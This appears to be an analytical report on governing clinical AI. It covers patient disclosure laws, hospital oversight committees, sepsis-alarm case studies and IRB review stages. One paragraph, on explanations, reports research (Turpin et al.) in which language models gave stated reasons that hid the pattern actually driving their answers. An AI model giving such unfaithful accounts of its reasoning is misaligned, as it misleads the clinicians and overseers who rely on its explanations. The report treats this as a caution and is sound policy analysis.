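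Disclosure also doesn't require formal consent, and a sentence in a test result takes far less time than a discussion and a signature. In another article, Kusterbeck describes guidance that would involve patients more as the AI becomes riskier, but she also reports that long consent procedures can confuse patients and interfere with good care.

*Navigating AI in Mental Health Care and Psychotherapy* (Brenner, Gutwald and colleagues, 2026) takes a more demanding position for its own field. It recommends that clinicians whose use of AI matters to treatment explain the AI's role and limits, the human oversight, the handling of data and the alternatives, and obtain consent where the law or professional rules require it. It acknowledges that nobody has tested whether its framework improves care. New Mexico has gone further. Since November 2025, counsellors and therapists regulated by its licensing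 board who use AI have had to address informed consent, human oversight and the client's ability to opt out.

More than half of respondents to the Pew survey wanted to know even about AI that scheduled appointments, which makes it harder to decide what to leave out. A hospital could publish a list of all its AI tools and notify individual patients only about those that affect their diagnosis or treatment.

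### What the law requires hospitals to tell patients

California's Assembly Bill 3030, in force since January 2025, applies when a hospital, clinic or doctor's office uses generative AI to write or speak to patients about their health. Its two main requirements are that the message carry a disclaimer that AI generated it and explain how to contact a human (Future of Privacy Forum, 2024). The law does not cover messages about appointments and bills (National Law Review).

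The law exempts any message that a licensed or certified health professional has "read and reviewed". Legislators added this exemption during discussion of the bill, according to the Medical Board of California (2024). It gives clinics a reason to have AI-written messages checked, which should protect patients if the checks are real. But it has the same weakness as the Illinois rule on treatment plans, because a doctor who clicks through forty drafts in a few minutes might claim the exemption for all of them. A patient who receives a message without a disclaimer also can't tell whether a doctor wrote it or approved a machine's draft.

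A 2025 Texas law requires doctors who use AI in diagnosis to tell the patient, even though they must also review the AI's records themselves (Pierce, *New Law Requires Texas Physicians to Disclose AI, Provide Guardians EHR Access*). A second law, which took effect in January 2026, requires doctors to inform patients in plain language by the date of treatment, or as soon as reasonably possible in an emergency, according to *New AI disclosure requirements for physicians passed into Texas law*, from the malpractice insurer TMLT.

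Lawyers disagree about how much the second Texas law covers. Arnall Golden Gregory's *Texas Requires Providers to Make Disclosures to Patients* warns that the law could affect virtually any AI used in connection with care. Reed Smith, another law firm, calls the wording "clunky" and expects the authorities to require a notice that patients are interacting with an AI system. Such a notice would suit a chatbot, but patients never interact with the program that reads their X-rays. A cautious clinic may put a general notice about AI on its intake form, where few patients will read it.

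Article 86 of the EU AI Act comes closest to a right to know who decided. People significantly affected by a decision based on a high-risk system can ask the organisation using it to explain the AI's role and the main elements of the decision, if they think the decision has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right covers only the uses that the Act lists individually, such as emergency triage, and not AI that is high-risk only because it is a certified medical device. A patient whom software had placed low in an emergency queue could therefore use Article 86, but a patient whose tumour was missed by software certified as a medical device could not. Because the Act's main duties for listed uses have been postponed, the right may do little for patients before December 2027.

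| Law | Was AI involved? | What was its role? | Why this result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California AB 3030 | Disclosed, unless a clinician reviewed the message | Partly, since a disclaimer suggests that no clinician reviewed it | Not required |
| Texas laws | Disclosed | Not specified | Not required |
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | On request, for listed uses | On request | Main elements, on request |

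The GDPR also gives people a right to meaningful information about the logic of solely automated decisions. In 2025 the EU's Court of Justice applied this right in the case of an Austrian customer who was refused a phone contract after an automated credit check. The court held that a complex formula would not be an adequate explanation, and that the customer had to be able to understand which of their personal data the system had used and how.

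### Reasons that mislead and facts that help

An explanation can also be easy to understand but misleading, as *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam, 2021) discusses. Suppose software reports pneumonia, and a coloured map highlights the lower part of one lung. The map shows which area influenced the result, but not which feature in that area. It might have been cloudy lung tissue, the edge of the heart or a flaw in the image. People looking at the map have to guess, and will tend to assume it was whatever they would have noticed themselves.

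Many explanations are also approximations, produced by a separate calculation after the software gives its result. They can be wrong about a particular patient even if they describe the software reasonably well on average. Ghassemi and colleagues accept that such methods can help developers find faults, but think thorough testing is a better basis for trusting the software's output. In the experiments described earlier, explanations often failed to protect clinicians from wrong advice, which supports their caution.

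Written reasons can mislead in a similar way. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin and colleagues (2023) gave language models example questions whose correct answer was always option A. The models became more likely to choose A on new questions, but they gave other reasons for the choice and didn't mention the pattern. Newer models may behave differently, but a fluent explanation is still weak evidence of how a program reached its answer.

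Some reasons are worth giving because the patient can check them. If Utah's software refuses a renewal because the pill bottle and the pharmacy record show different doses, the patient may know which is out of date. A patient who is told about the mismatch could help correct the mistake without knowing how the software works.

Most patients will find it more useful to know how the software performed in testing than how it reasons. The results are easiest to understand as counts, which have to come from the right group of films. If the software has classed a patient's film as normal, the hospital should tell the patient how often the software missed something serious on films it classed as normal (about one in 400 in the silent trial at five NHS sites), not the much lower rate for all films.

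The patient should also know what the software can't detect. Someone who hears only that software checking for tuberculosis gave a "clear" result might reasonably think it had ruled out lung cancer too. If the hospital hasn't tested the software on people like the patient, it should say so.

Information about human review is more useful if the hospital also reports how often the review changes the result. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) gives an example from WISeR, a Medicare pilot in six states that uses AI to help decide whether to approve treatments in advance. In Texas, the software approved 62% of requests, and clinician review raised the figure to 84%. Clinicians therefore approved about 22 of every 38 requests that the software had not. A patient told only that "AI assists our reviewers" would not know how much human review mattered.

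Finally, patients need to know how to ask for a human decision, how long it will take and whether it costs more. Without this information, a notice may worry them without telling them what they can do about it.

### Where hospitals get these facts

Hospitals depend on software makers for much of this information, and the US government has just stopped requiring some of them to provide it. From January 2025, makers of federally certified record systems had to show users 31 facts about any predictive tool they supplied, such as a sepsis alert. These included who developed and funded the tool, its intended patients, the data behind it, its test results and its known risks. The California Attorney General (2026) compared these "model cards" to nutrition labels.

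The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which runs the certification programme, proposed dropping the cards in December 2025. It received more than 6,400 comments on the wider set of changes. TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule* reports that the American Hospital Association asked ONC to keep the decision-support requirements. ONC dropped the cards anyway in a final rule published on 28 October 2026. According to National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification*, the requirement ends on 28 December 2026, as does a related duty on makers to manage the risks of their predictive tools.

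ONC argued that clinicians rarely opened the cards while treating patients, that the requirement discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms was a matter for the FDA and anti-discrimination rules. It is probably right about clinicians, since a doctor on a night shift has no time to read about a program's training data. But according to Nonalgorithmic, commenters replied that the real readers were the hospital staff who choose, buy and monitor software. A committee needs to read the card only once to make a decision that affects thousands of patients, so how often doctors open it is a poor measure of its value.

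The FDA will fill only part of the gap, because it does not review decision support that is exempt from device law. To qualify for the exemption, software must let doctors independently review the basis for its recommendations. That may help a doctor with one patient, but it doesn't guarantee the hospital a standard set of facts for comparing products.

Makers can still provide the cards voluntarily, and hospitals can demand them in contracts, though this will be easier for a large hospital group than for a small rural hospital with little bargaining power. Hospitals are unlikely to get lower prices in return, according to Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026), because ONC assumes that makers will spend their savings on innovation. The agency may return to AI oversight in its next set of rules, but according to Legal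 500's *HTI-5 Promotes Deregulatory Certification Actions, Leaves Information Blocking Rules Untouched* (2026), it is unclear whether it will bring back any transparency requirement.

### What research participants should be told

Research consent forms can go into more detail than a notice in ordinary care. The University of Washington issued guidance in August 2025 for AI studies that its medical school leads and that enrol its patients or use their data. Where researchers need participants' consent, the form should cover the following, in addition to the usual elements:

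- The study uses AI, and the AI has a stated role, such as producing predictions, classifications or decisions.
- The system is either static, so its performance should be predictable, or adaptive, so it keeps learning during use.
- If applicable, a human will or will not review the output before it influences decisions.
- Researchers may reuse, share or sell the data, and participants will or will not share in any profit.
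- Researchers may keep data after a participant withdraws, and there are limits to removing it from the model.
- The AI may make wrong predictions, be biased, or allow someone to identify participants from anonymous data.
- The output may change as researchers update the system, and the study has specified safeguards against these risks.

The item on human review is well worded in specifying review *before* the output influences a decision. A study in which doctors checked renewals after the pharmacy had received them could not present this as prior review. But "if applicable" is a weakness, because a research team might think the item doesn't apply when nobody reviews the output, which is when participants most need to know. It would be safer to require a statement about human review in every study where the output can affect care.

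The list also leaves out how accurate the software is compared with a clinician. Participants will find it hard to weigh a warning about "incorrect predictions" without knowing roughly how often they occur and how often a doctor would make the same mistake. The usual elements of consent do include the alternatives to taking part, so the form should already tell participants how to get ordinary care instead.

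With an adaptive system, the program a participant agreed to in March may behave differently by September. The university advises researchers to consider whether such changes could affect a participant's willingness to continue and whether to ask for consent again.

A form is useful only if someone has discussed it with the participant or patient. In *Saucedo v. Sharp HealthCare*, a California lawsuit over ordinary care, a patient alleges that an AI note-taking program recorded conversations without proper consent while the medical notes stated that patients had agreed. The court has not decided whether this is true, but a hospital that uses software to write its notes should check that the notes don't record consent patients never gave.

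### Two sample notices

Notices for ordinary care have to be much shorter, and they should not substitute reassurance for information. The model notice in TMLT's *Texas physicians must disclose use of AI under new state rules* ends by assuring patients that privacy and the quality of treatment remain the practice's highest priorities. That is probably true, but it doesn't help a patient decide whether to ask for a second reading.

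Both notices below are illustrations. In the X-ray notice, the accuracy figures and the testing gap are invented. In the eye notice, the waiting time is invented, but the accuracy figure comes from the IDx-DR trial described earlier.

> *Illustration for advisory use: chest X-ray*
>
> Software marks areas of your X-ray that may need a closer look. A radiologist reads the whole X-ray, decides what it shows and signs the report before we send you the result. The radiologist can reject anything the software marks. In our tests, the software by itself missed 10 of every 100 lung nodules. We have not tested it on people who have had lung surgery. You can call the X-ray desk to ask about your result or request a second radiologist.

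> *Illustration for autonomous use: diabetic eye check*
>
> Software will check photographs of your eyes for damage from diabetes and decide whether you need to see an eye specialist. No doctor will look at the photographs before you get the result. In a trial, the software found 87 of every 100 people who had more than mild damage and missed 13. It does not check for other eye diseases, so contact an eye doctor if your sight changes, even if your result is normal. You can choose to have a specialist examine you instead, but the current wait is six weeks. The clinic's medical director is responsible for this service, and you can reach her through the front desk.

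Each notice is accurate only while the service works as described. If the radiologists began reading some films after patients had received their results, the hospital would have to rewrite the X-ray notice. Utah's service would need a new notice at each phase, as the doctors reviewed less.

A hospital can also test a notice before using it. It could give the eye notice to twenty patients and ask them whether a doctor will look at their photographs before they get the result. If several wrongly answer yes, the notice has failed, even if it meets every legal requirement.

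## How hospital committees assign decisions in ordinary care

A hospital can write an accurate notice only after someone has decided who acts on the machine output. In ordinary care, the hospital AI committee should decide this, but hospitals have put many tools into use without making anyone responsible for deciding. The best-known example is a sepsis alarm.

### A sepsis alarm that spread through the records system

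Epic, the largest supplier of hospital record systems in the United States, built a model that estimates each patient's risk of sepsis from their record. Hundreds of hospitals used the model, which they could switch on in software they already had. They treated it as ordinary care, so it did not go through research review, and the FDA had not cleared it as a device.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong et al., 2021) tested a sepsis prediction model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. For every 1,000 stays, the model would have raised an alarm for about 181 patients, of whom 22 had sepsis, and missed another 44 patients with sepsis. Clinicians had already given antibiotics promptly to many of those 22, so only about one alarm in 38 identified a patient with sepsis whose treatment was late.

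Epic had reported much better accuracy, and it objected that the researchers had ignored the tuning a hospital needs to do before using the model. That may be a fair defence, but it also means that a hospital that used the model without tuning it had little reason to expect the accuracy Epic had reported.

In 2022 Epic revised the model and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' data before using it. The FDA now regards sepsis alarms of this kind as devices, and in 2024 it authorised one from another company, Prenosis. *Clinical Domain*, a chapter on AI in academic medical centres, describes the Cleveland Clinic's use of a newer system from Bayesian Health, which the clinic first tested locally. Over more than 760,000 patient encounters, the system found 46% more sepsis cases than older tools and gave a tenth as many false alarms.

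These are the clinic's own figures. The alarms also came 5.7 hours before antibiotic treatment, but this doesn't show that patients got antibiotics sooner because of the alarms, or that more of them survived.

*Beyond the algorithm* (Agyei, 2026) includes the Epic model among several cases of an "accountability vacuum", in which the law still applies but nobody has clearly assigned the work of choosing, testing, monitoring and correcting the software. At Michigan's alarm rate, for example, someone has to see about eight patients to find one with sepsis. Unless the hospital names that person, the alarm may go to several people who each assume that another will respond.

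### From request to withdrawal

Some large hospitals have published procedures that prevent this. *A framework for the oversight and local deployment of safe and high-quality prediction models* (Bedoya et al., 2022) describes the one at Duke Health. Each model goes through four phases: development, a silent evaluation, a test of its effectiveness in care, and general use. An oversight committee has to approve each move to the next phase. Duke was managing 52 models this way when the article appeared.

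This invented example shows decisions that a committee with a similar procedure might make about a sepsis alarm. Each row contains a decision about who acts on the output.

| Step | What the committee decides |
|---|---|
| Intake | The alarm may call a nurse to the patient. It may not order antibiotics, and staff may not use a low score to rule out sepsis. |
| Risk tier | High, because a wrong output could delay urgent treatment. |
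| Local test | The nurses can answer six alarms a shift, so the threshold must not produce more. |
| Silent trial | Nobody treating patients sees the output or acts on it. |
| Assigned reviewer | The ward nurse sees the patient within 15 minutes, and a doctor decides on treatment. The rapid-response nurse takes any alarm that the ward nurse hasn't answered. |
| Launch | Two wards use the alarm first. |
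| Monitoring | A named doctor examines missed cases and unanswered alarms every month. |
| Withdrawal | The same doctor can switch the alarm off, and the wards go back to their usual checks. |

The prohibited use in the first row is as important as the permitted one. Michigan's results suggest that the original Epic model missed two-thirds of sepsis cases, so a doctor who was reassured by the absence of an alert would often have been wrong. *Operationalizing AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Biomarkers*, which covers heart tests that use AI, proposes that the committee approve a list of prohibited uses before launch, along with the eligible patients, the clinician responsible for the tool and the route for reporting incidents.

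Regulatory clearance can't replace the local test. In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Lunde (2026) searched trial registers and journals for studies of every AI device the FDA had cleared up to December 2025. Only 34 were linked to registered prospective trials, and only three had been studied for outcomes such as deaths or readmissions. The other devices may well help patients, but a committee usually can't tell from published trials. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI*, a review of earlier reviews, adds that regulatory documents and vendors' figures may not show how well a tool suits a particular hospital's patients and ways of working.

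The local test should also cover how many patients the staff have time to help, because a model's usefulness depends partly on this. *Standing on FURM Ground* (Callahan et al., 2024) describes Stanford Health Care's procedure for assessing whether a model is fair, useful and reliable. The procedure combines an ethical review, financial projections and simulations of how useful the model would be in practice. Of the first six tools Stanford assessed this way, two moved on to planning and implementation.

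A hospital that admits 100 patients a day would get about 18 alarms a day at Michigan's rate, and about two of those patients would have sepsis. If a nurse spends 20 minutes on each alarm, the hospital needs roughly six hours of nursing time a day. If it can't spare that time, it could raise the threshold and miss more cases, pay for another nurse, or leave the alarm off. All three are decisions about patient care, so an IT department should not make them alone.

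NYU Langone Health runs new tools in the background for months before clinicians see any output, says its chief health informatics officer, Paul Testa, in TechTarget's *6 clinician training strategies for AI clinical decision support*. It then sends live alerts to a small group of physicians. For example, a tool for dangerous diagnoses in the emergency department goes first to a few physician leaders, who check whether the alerts are accurate, timely and relevant.

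The second stage is necessary because a silent trial can't show how people will respond to an alert. But physician leaders who have agreed to test a tool are probably more attentive than a tired junior doctor on a night shift, so a hospital should repeat the test with the people who will receive the alerts before general use. Vanderbilt University Medical Center puts experienced users on the wards when a tool goes live, which should help staff with early problems but may make the first weeks look better than later ones.

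A committee that assigns a reviewer also needs to define the reviewer's task. According to The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026), the law professor Nicholson Price wants hospitals to give clinicians clear and limited oversight roles that don't interfere with their other duties. "The clinician remains responsible" is too vague to meet this standard, because it doesn't tell a nurse what to check or how quickly. A hospital could instead write, "The ward nurse measures blood pressure and temperature within 15 minutes and calls a doctor if either is abnormal," and later check whether nurses did it.

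After launch, the committee needs to monitor the reviewers as well as the software. *Clinical Domain* gives the example of programs that listen to a consultation and draft the doctor's note. A doctor who signs a draft in under a minute has almost certainly not reviewed it, so the hospital should track how quickly doctors sign.

The chapter also recommends that hospitals set the limits of acceptable performance before launch and decide how to respond if a tool crosses them, for example by retraining, suspending or retiring it. This is sensible because a hospital that has spent a year installing a tool will be reluctant to admit that it works badly. But the limits have no agreed standard. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI* lists which measurements should trigger action as an open research question, so committees will have to use their own judgement for now.

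Withdrawing an alarm also changes who does the work. If nurses have relied on it for a year and stopped doing some of their own checks, switching it off leaves those checks undone until the nurses resume them. An update that doubles the number of alarms can have a similar effect. The committee should therefore know about an update before it arrives, and review staffing as well as accuracy.

### What national guidance covers

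The Joint Commission, the main accreditor of US hospitals, issued the guidance *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare* in September 2025 with the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), whose members include health systems, technology companies and patient advocates. The guidance has seven elements: governance, patient privacy and transparency, data security, quality monitoring, safety reporting, bias, and training. None is about dividing clinical decisions between software and staff.

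The section on monitoring comes closest. Its advice is for hospitals to consider how directly a tool affects decisions about patients and what could go wrong if it performs badly. Tools that "inform or drive clinical decisions" need more frequent checks than those that help with paperwork. This is useful, but a committee should also separate software that suggests a diagnosis from software that effectively makes one.

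Hospitals should also name the people responsible for monitoring each tool and, before signing a contract, discuss with the vendor how to share that work. These steps assign responsibility for the software's performance, but a hospital could take both without deciding who responds to an alarm.

In 2026 the Joint Commission added a voluntary AI certification. Fierce Healthcare's *Joint Commission launches voluntary AI certification program for healthcare organizations* reports that the certification covers five areas, including governance, data management and monitoring. It certifies the organisation, not its software, and the law firm Hooper Lundy & Bookman notes that it does not assess whether a use is appropriate. A certified hospital could therefore let software make a decision that most doctors think software shouldn't make, as long as the hospital had a proper process for approving that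 use.

The AMA's *AI Tool Evaluation Guide* (2025) comes closer to addressing who decides. It is for physicians who are assessing a product, and most of it concerns safety, test data and procurement. But it also tells physicians to establish whether the output "informs or automates a clinical action", who must review and act on it, and how much oversight safe use requires. For software that looks for bleeding in the brain on a scan, the guide says the hospital should document which systems receive the signal, how the signal changes the order of work, and who must follow it up.

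The AMA built the guide around model cards, which may be harder to get once the federal requirement for them ends. But the hospital itself has to answer the most important question in assigning decisions, which is who will act on the output.

In October 2026 the AMA published a framework for agentic AI, meaning software that carries out tasks with some independence. Kallur, in *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework*, quotes its central principle that "clinical authority should be earned through evidence and maintained through demonstrated performance". Under the framework, a hospital would define what the software may do and under what oversight, and revise both as evidence accumulates. It would hold people accountable according to their authority, control, knowledge of the risk and ability to prevent harm.

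This document is the most direct of the group about who decides, and the last point would protect a doctor who signs the output but has no real power to change it. But a hospital that adopts the principle still has to set a figure for how safe the software must be. Utah's agreement with Doctronic has no such figure.

| Guidance | What it requires on who decides | Main subject |
|---|---|---|
| Joint Commission and CHAI, 2025 | More monitoring for tools closer to patient care | Governance, data and safety |
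| Joint Commission certification, 2026 | No judgement on whether a use is appropriate | The organisation's processes |
| AMA evaluation guide | Whether output informs or automates, and who reviews and acts on it | Safety and procurement |
| AMA agentic framework, 2026 | What the software may do, under what oversight, and who is accountable | Allocation of decisions |

None of this binds hospitals. The Joint Commission had not made its guidance a condition of accreditation when Palmieri, Robertson and Cohen (2026) assessed it in *New Guidance on Responsible Use of AI*. They still expect it to affect lawsuits, because courts consider guidance from reputable bodies when deciding what counts as reasonable care. A doctor could cite it to argue that the hospital, not the doctor, had the duty to test the software.

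### How many hospitals do the work

Palmieri and colleagues cite a national survey, published in 2025, of US hospitals that use AI or other predictive models. Of these, 61% had tested a model's accuracy on their own data, and 44% had tested for bias. The answers don't show how good the tests were, or whether hospitals had tested all their tools or only some. In radiology, Pew Charitable Trusts' *Research Reveals Gaps in Oversight of Artificial Intelligence for Radiology* (2025) reports that about a quarter of hospitals were using FDA-cleared imaging AI in 2022, with little comprehensive piloting or monitoring. Practice may have improved since then.

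Large, wealthy hospitals can lack good procedures. Becker's Hospital Review's *Academic medical centers grapple with AI governance* describes a study that found three kinds of governance at academic centres. Some had thorough, explicit procedures, and others were adapting the ones they used for older decision support. In the third kind, one person decided whether to use a model, without consistent requirements for evaluating it. Even if that person has excellent judgement, the hospital could lose its whole system of oversight when they change jobs.

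Few clinicians seem to know of any written policy that divides decisions between clinicians and AI tools. TechTarget's *Survey* describes a March 2026 poll of 355 US doctors and nurses, published by Wolters Kluwer Health, which sells clinical information products. Only 27% said their organisation had a published policy on generative AI. Of those who knew of a policy, 22% knew of one that set out the responsibilities of clinicians and AI tools. This smaller group was about 6% of everyone polled, or roughly 21 people.

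Some of the others may work in hospitals with good policies that they have never seen. But people can't carry out an allocation of decisions they don't know about, so low awareness is still a problem.

In *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight*, a short news item about a review of 12 studies of clinical AI in use, Yesil (2026) concludes that human oversight vanishes once the software goes live. Nearly all the projects had involved clinicians in development and testing, but none of the studies reported a formal way for clinicians to oversee the tool after launch.

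That conclusion goes too far. Yesil doesn't name the review, so it's hard to check how the reviewers chose the studies or what they counted as a formal mechanism. More importantly, a study can leave out oversight that existed. Researchers who want to show that a model is accurate often write little about how the hospital uses it. *Performance of predictive AI-based clinical decision support systems across clinical domains*, a separate review, found that 32 of 50 studies gave only technical results, with nothing on workflow or how often clinicians used the tool.

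Twelve studies is also a small sample. Even if they had been chosen at random, finding no mechanism reported in any of them would be compatible with up to 22% of such studies reporting one. The result is a good reason to require researchers to describe oversight after launch, but it is poor evidence of how many hospitals have it. Surveying hospitals directly and then inspecting their records would give much better evidence.

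### Whether small hospitals can do it

Nearly two-thirds of US hospitals have fewer than 100 beds, and many are rural and short of money. Palmieri and colleagues argue that such hospitals may be unable to carry out independent bias audits and risk analyses, and are more likely to buy a finished product and trust the vendor. If so, the guidance could widen the gap between rich and poor hospitals. Those that can't comply may be less safe and more exposed to legal liability, although courts may take their limited resources into account.

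The Joint Commission and CHAI have tried to reduce the burden. Under their guidance, a hospital can use its existing quality and patient safety committees instead of a separate AI team, and can get monitoring tools from vendors. The certification is open to critical access hospitals, which are small and mostly rural, according to Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification*. These measures help with meetings and paperwork but not with the lack of expertise. A vendor that monitors its own product also has an interest in finding that it works.

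Money would not solve the whole problem either, because a small hospital has too few patients for some of the tests. A hospital with 2,000 stays a year would see about 130 sepsis cases if sepsis were as common there as at Michigan. If the alarm caught a third of them, the hospital could estimate that share from a year of data to within about eight percentage points, which is precise enough to notice a bad product. But for an ethnic group that makes up a tenth of its patients, it would have about 13 cases and a margin of about 26 points, so it couldn't tell whether the alarm was missing half of that group's cases or nine in ten.

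Palmieri and colleagues want an authoritative body to do most of the testing once. They compare this to the licensing of doctors, which spares hospitals from having to examine every physician's competence from scratch. No such body exists for AI. CHAI proposed a network of private laboratories to test algorithms for hospitals. The Biden administration supported this approach, but the Trump administration opposes it. Critics also worry that CHAI could favour the largest vendors because it has so many industry members. The FDA could do more, but it would need a much bigger budget, and it has concentrated on software that works without a physician in the loop. As a result, the tools that hospitals most often have to judge for themselves are those that depend on a clinician to catch errors.

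Central testing is the better way to check accuracy and bias, especially if it pools results from many small hospitals. Until it exists, neighbouring hospitals that use the same product could combine their data, or a large hospital could share its tests with smaller ones that have similar patients.

But a central body can't know who is on duty in a particular hospital at night. A ward manager, a doctor and a nurse can decide in one meeting, without data scientists, who will answer the sepsis alarm, how quickly, and who will take over if that person is busy. If the only nurse on the night shift can't leave her other patients to answer it, the hospital should arrange for someone else to respond or not rely on the alarm at night.

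## How institutional review boards set the line in a study

When a hospital tests software as research, an IRB has to approve the study, and the board can limit what the software does until the study ends. The federal criteria for approving research don't mention AI, so universities and research groups have written their own procedures.

A board must first establish whether a study tests the software or only uses it as a tool. NIH's example of the first is a program that detects cancer on scans, and its example of the second is software that collects data from medical records. (NIH now uses "Super Intelligence" instead of "AI" on its page, following Executive Order 14434, so a board may see either term in an application.) Studies that test clinical software are where a board may have to decide between a machine's judgement and a clinician's.

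### Review in three stages

Most of the new procedures let software affect patients only after it has passed earlier tests. Eto (2024), in *A Streamlined & Compliant IRB Review of Artificial Intelligence*, a set of slides from the Mayo Clinic, divides the work into three phases. In the first, researchers build a program from old records, such as one that uses MRI scans to predict how rectal cancers will respond to treatment. In the second, they test the program on new data, such as by running a heart ultrasound program on images from equipment new to the program, and keep all the results on a research server. In the third, they use the program in real care.

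In the second phase, the output may not influence treatment or determine who can join a study, and it has to stay out of medical records. The third phase begins as soon as a clinician might see the output before giving the usual care. If a hospital displayed a score beside each X-ray and told radiologists to ignore it, the study would be in the third phase, because some of them might look.

MRCT Center's *Framework for Review of Clinical Research Involving AI* (2025), which a research-policy group wrote with the review company WCG, calls the stages discovery, translation and deployment. The University of Washington drew on this framework and on an earlier paper by Eto for its own rules:

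| Stage | What researchers do | Limit on the output | Usual review at Washington |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery | Build the program and explore possible uses | May not affect care, or reach records, patients or clinicians for use in care | Expedited |
| Translation | Measure performance and look for risks | May not affect care | Expedited, generally with advice from AI experts |
| Deployment | Test benefits and safety in real use | May affect care | More often the full board, generally with advice from AI experts |

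In expedited review, one or more experienced members can approve the study without a full meeting. Washington reviews only one stage at a time, and researchers must submit a new application or an amendment before they start the next. The board can then see how the software performed before it allows anyone to act on the output.

The stages suit a program with a single function. Software that reads X-rays might be ready to sort a worklist but far from ready to report films alone, so a board should assign a stage to each function. Otherwise a good result on sorting could lead to deployment of the whole product.

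Deployment also covers very different arrangements, from a score that a doctor may ignore to a program that acts by itself. The MRCT Center tries to separate these with five sets of questions on human agency:

1. Will the AI act unsupervised, or must a person decide before anything changes?
2. Have the researchers considered how the output will fit into clinical work and influence a professional's decisions?
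3. What will preserve human judgement in critical decisions?
4. Have the researchers assessed the possible harms to participants, and what benefits and risks do they expect in this setting?
5. What training will the study team and clinical staff receive?

These five questions are a good start, but a research team could answer them all without showing that the human check works. The framework does recommend that a protocol name the people who will review the output and require them to review it before it influences care. A board should also ask how much time the reviewers will have, what they will see, and how often they caught the software's errors in earlier tests.

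The US Department of Veterans Affairs asks researchers to state the AI's role more plainly. *Informing the ethical review of human subjects research utilizing artificial intelligence* (Makridis, Boese and colleagues, 2023) describes a form on which applicants must tick one of three boxes: the AI informs human decisions, drives decisions with human oversight, or is fully autonomous. This makes it harder to rely on a vague phrase like "decision support". But a research team may honestly tick the first box for software that doctors follow nearly every time. Univo IRB, a commercial review board, takes the FDA's 2026 guidance on decision support to mean that boards must judge for themselves whether a clinician can exercise independent judgement.

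### What a silent trial can settle

A silent trial is part of the translation stage, and is usually the last test before clinicians see the output. It shows how the software performs on the hospital's current patients and machines, including on blurred films that researchers might have left out of a dataset. It also shows what share of the films the software labels normal contain signs of something serious, which is the figure a board most needs before it lets software report films alone.

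A silent trial can't show how radiologists will respond to a program's output, so a board that approves deployment is approving the first real test of the radiologists. The study should therefore measure their errors as well as the software's.

Patients usually don't know they are in a silent trial. The trial adds nothing to their care, so the main risk is to their privacy. Under Washington's guidance, research on existing data may qualify for a waiver of consent if it poses no more than minimal risk. The MRCT Center asks boards to consider whether some studies that qualify for a waiver should seek consent anyway.

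Hidden output poses a harder problem when it is right. Suppose the software marks a nodule on the smoker's film, the radiologist overlooks it, and the mark sits on a research server for a year while the tumour grows. The researchers did not cause the radiologist's error, and without the study the mark would not exist. But they hold information that could save his life, and a study design that stops anyone from looking at it is hard to defend.

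Once the radiologist has signed the report, the study team can compare it with the software's output within a few days and have a second radiologist read any film where the software found something serious that the report did not mention. If the second radiologist confirms the finding, the hospital corrects the report. This is better than showing the output to the treating staff at once, which would end the silent trial. It affects the study very little, because both answers have already been recorded.

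This safeguard fits poorly with the staged rules, because Washington forbids translation research to affect patients' care and a corrected report does affect it. The board could approve the correction in advance as a safety procedure, on the grounds that a radiologist made the finding, or it could classify the trial as deployment and review it more fully. Either is better than reading the rule so strictly that a patient goes without treatment. The second reader also needs a threshold for what counts as serious, because a program that raises many false alarms could create more reading than the hospital can manage.

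Researchers should fix the length of the trial beforehand. By the rule of three, they would need 3,000 "normal" films without a serious miss to show that the true rate is probably below one in 1,000. If the software classes a fifth of films as normal, as it did in the NHS silent trial, the trial has to cover 15,000 films. A shorter trial would leave later patients with a risk that nobody had measured, while a much longer one would withhold a useful tool from patients after the answer was reasonably clear.

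### What the law lets a board demand

The board can set these conditions because it may approve only research that meets certain criteria. The main criteria are in section 46.111 of the federal rules on human research (Code of Federal Regulations, 2020), which requires researchers to minimise risks by using a sound design that does not expose people to unnecessary risk and, whenever appropriate, by using procedures that participants are already undergoing for diagnosis or treatment.

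The last requirement is very useful for clinical AI. Radiologists already read the hospital's X-rays, so a board can ask why a study needs to remove that reading. If researchers want to know how often the software misses a tumour, they can find out while radiologists keep reading the X-rays. They would need to remove the reading only to learn something else, such as whether radiologists with fewer films to read do better on the rest.

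Because a study must have a sound design, a board can also reject one that is too small, such as a trial of autonomous reporting with only 250 films.

Risks must also be reasonable in relation to the expected benefits to participants and the importance of the knowledge the study should produce. Under the same section of the Code of Federal Regulations, boards should consider only the risks and benefits of the research itself, not those of treatment participants would receive anyway. If software misses ten tumours and radiologists would have missed four of them, the study adds six misses. A hospital's savings on radiologists' pay don't count as a benefit to participants, but a shorter wait for results does.

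The FDA has its own approval criteria for studies of devices and other products, and the text on FindLaw closely matches these passages. A study of diagnostic software may have to satisfy both sets of rules.

### When a study also needs the FDA's permission

A company or hospital that wants to test an unapproved medical device on people normally needs an investigational device exemption (IDE), which is the FDA's permission to use the device in a study. eCFR's *§ 812.2 Applicability* sets out the routes that matter most for software:

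| Route | When it applies | Who must approve the study |
|---|---|---|
| Exempt because of earlier clearance | The FDA found the device equivalent to an older one, and the study uses it as labelled | The IRB |
| Exempt diagnostic device | Testing is non-invasive and puts no energy into the patient, and an established method confirms the diagnosis | The IRB |
| Abbreviated rules | The device does not pose a significant risk | The IRB, unless the FDA asks for an application |
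| Full IDE | The device poses a significant risk | The FDA and the IRB |

The table leaves out some conditions, such as those on labelling and on sampling procedures that could be dangerous. "Exempt" means only that most of the IDE rules don't apply, so an exempt study of software can still need IRB approval.

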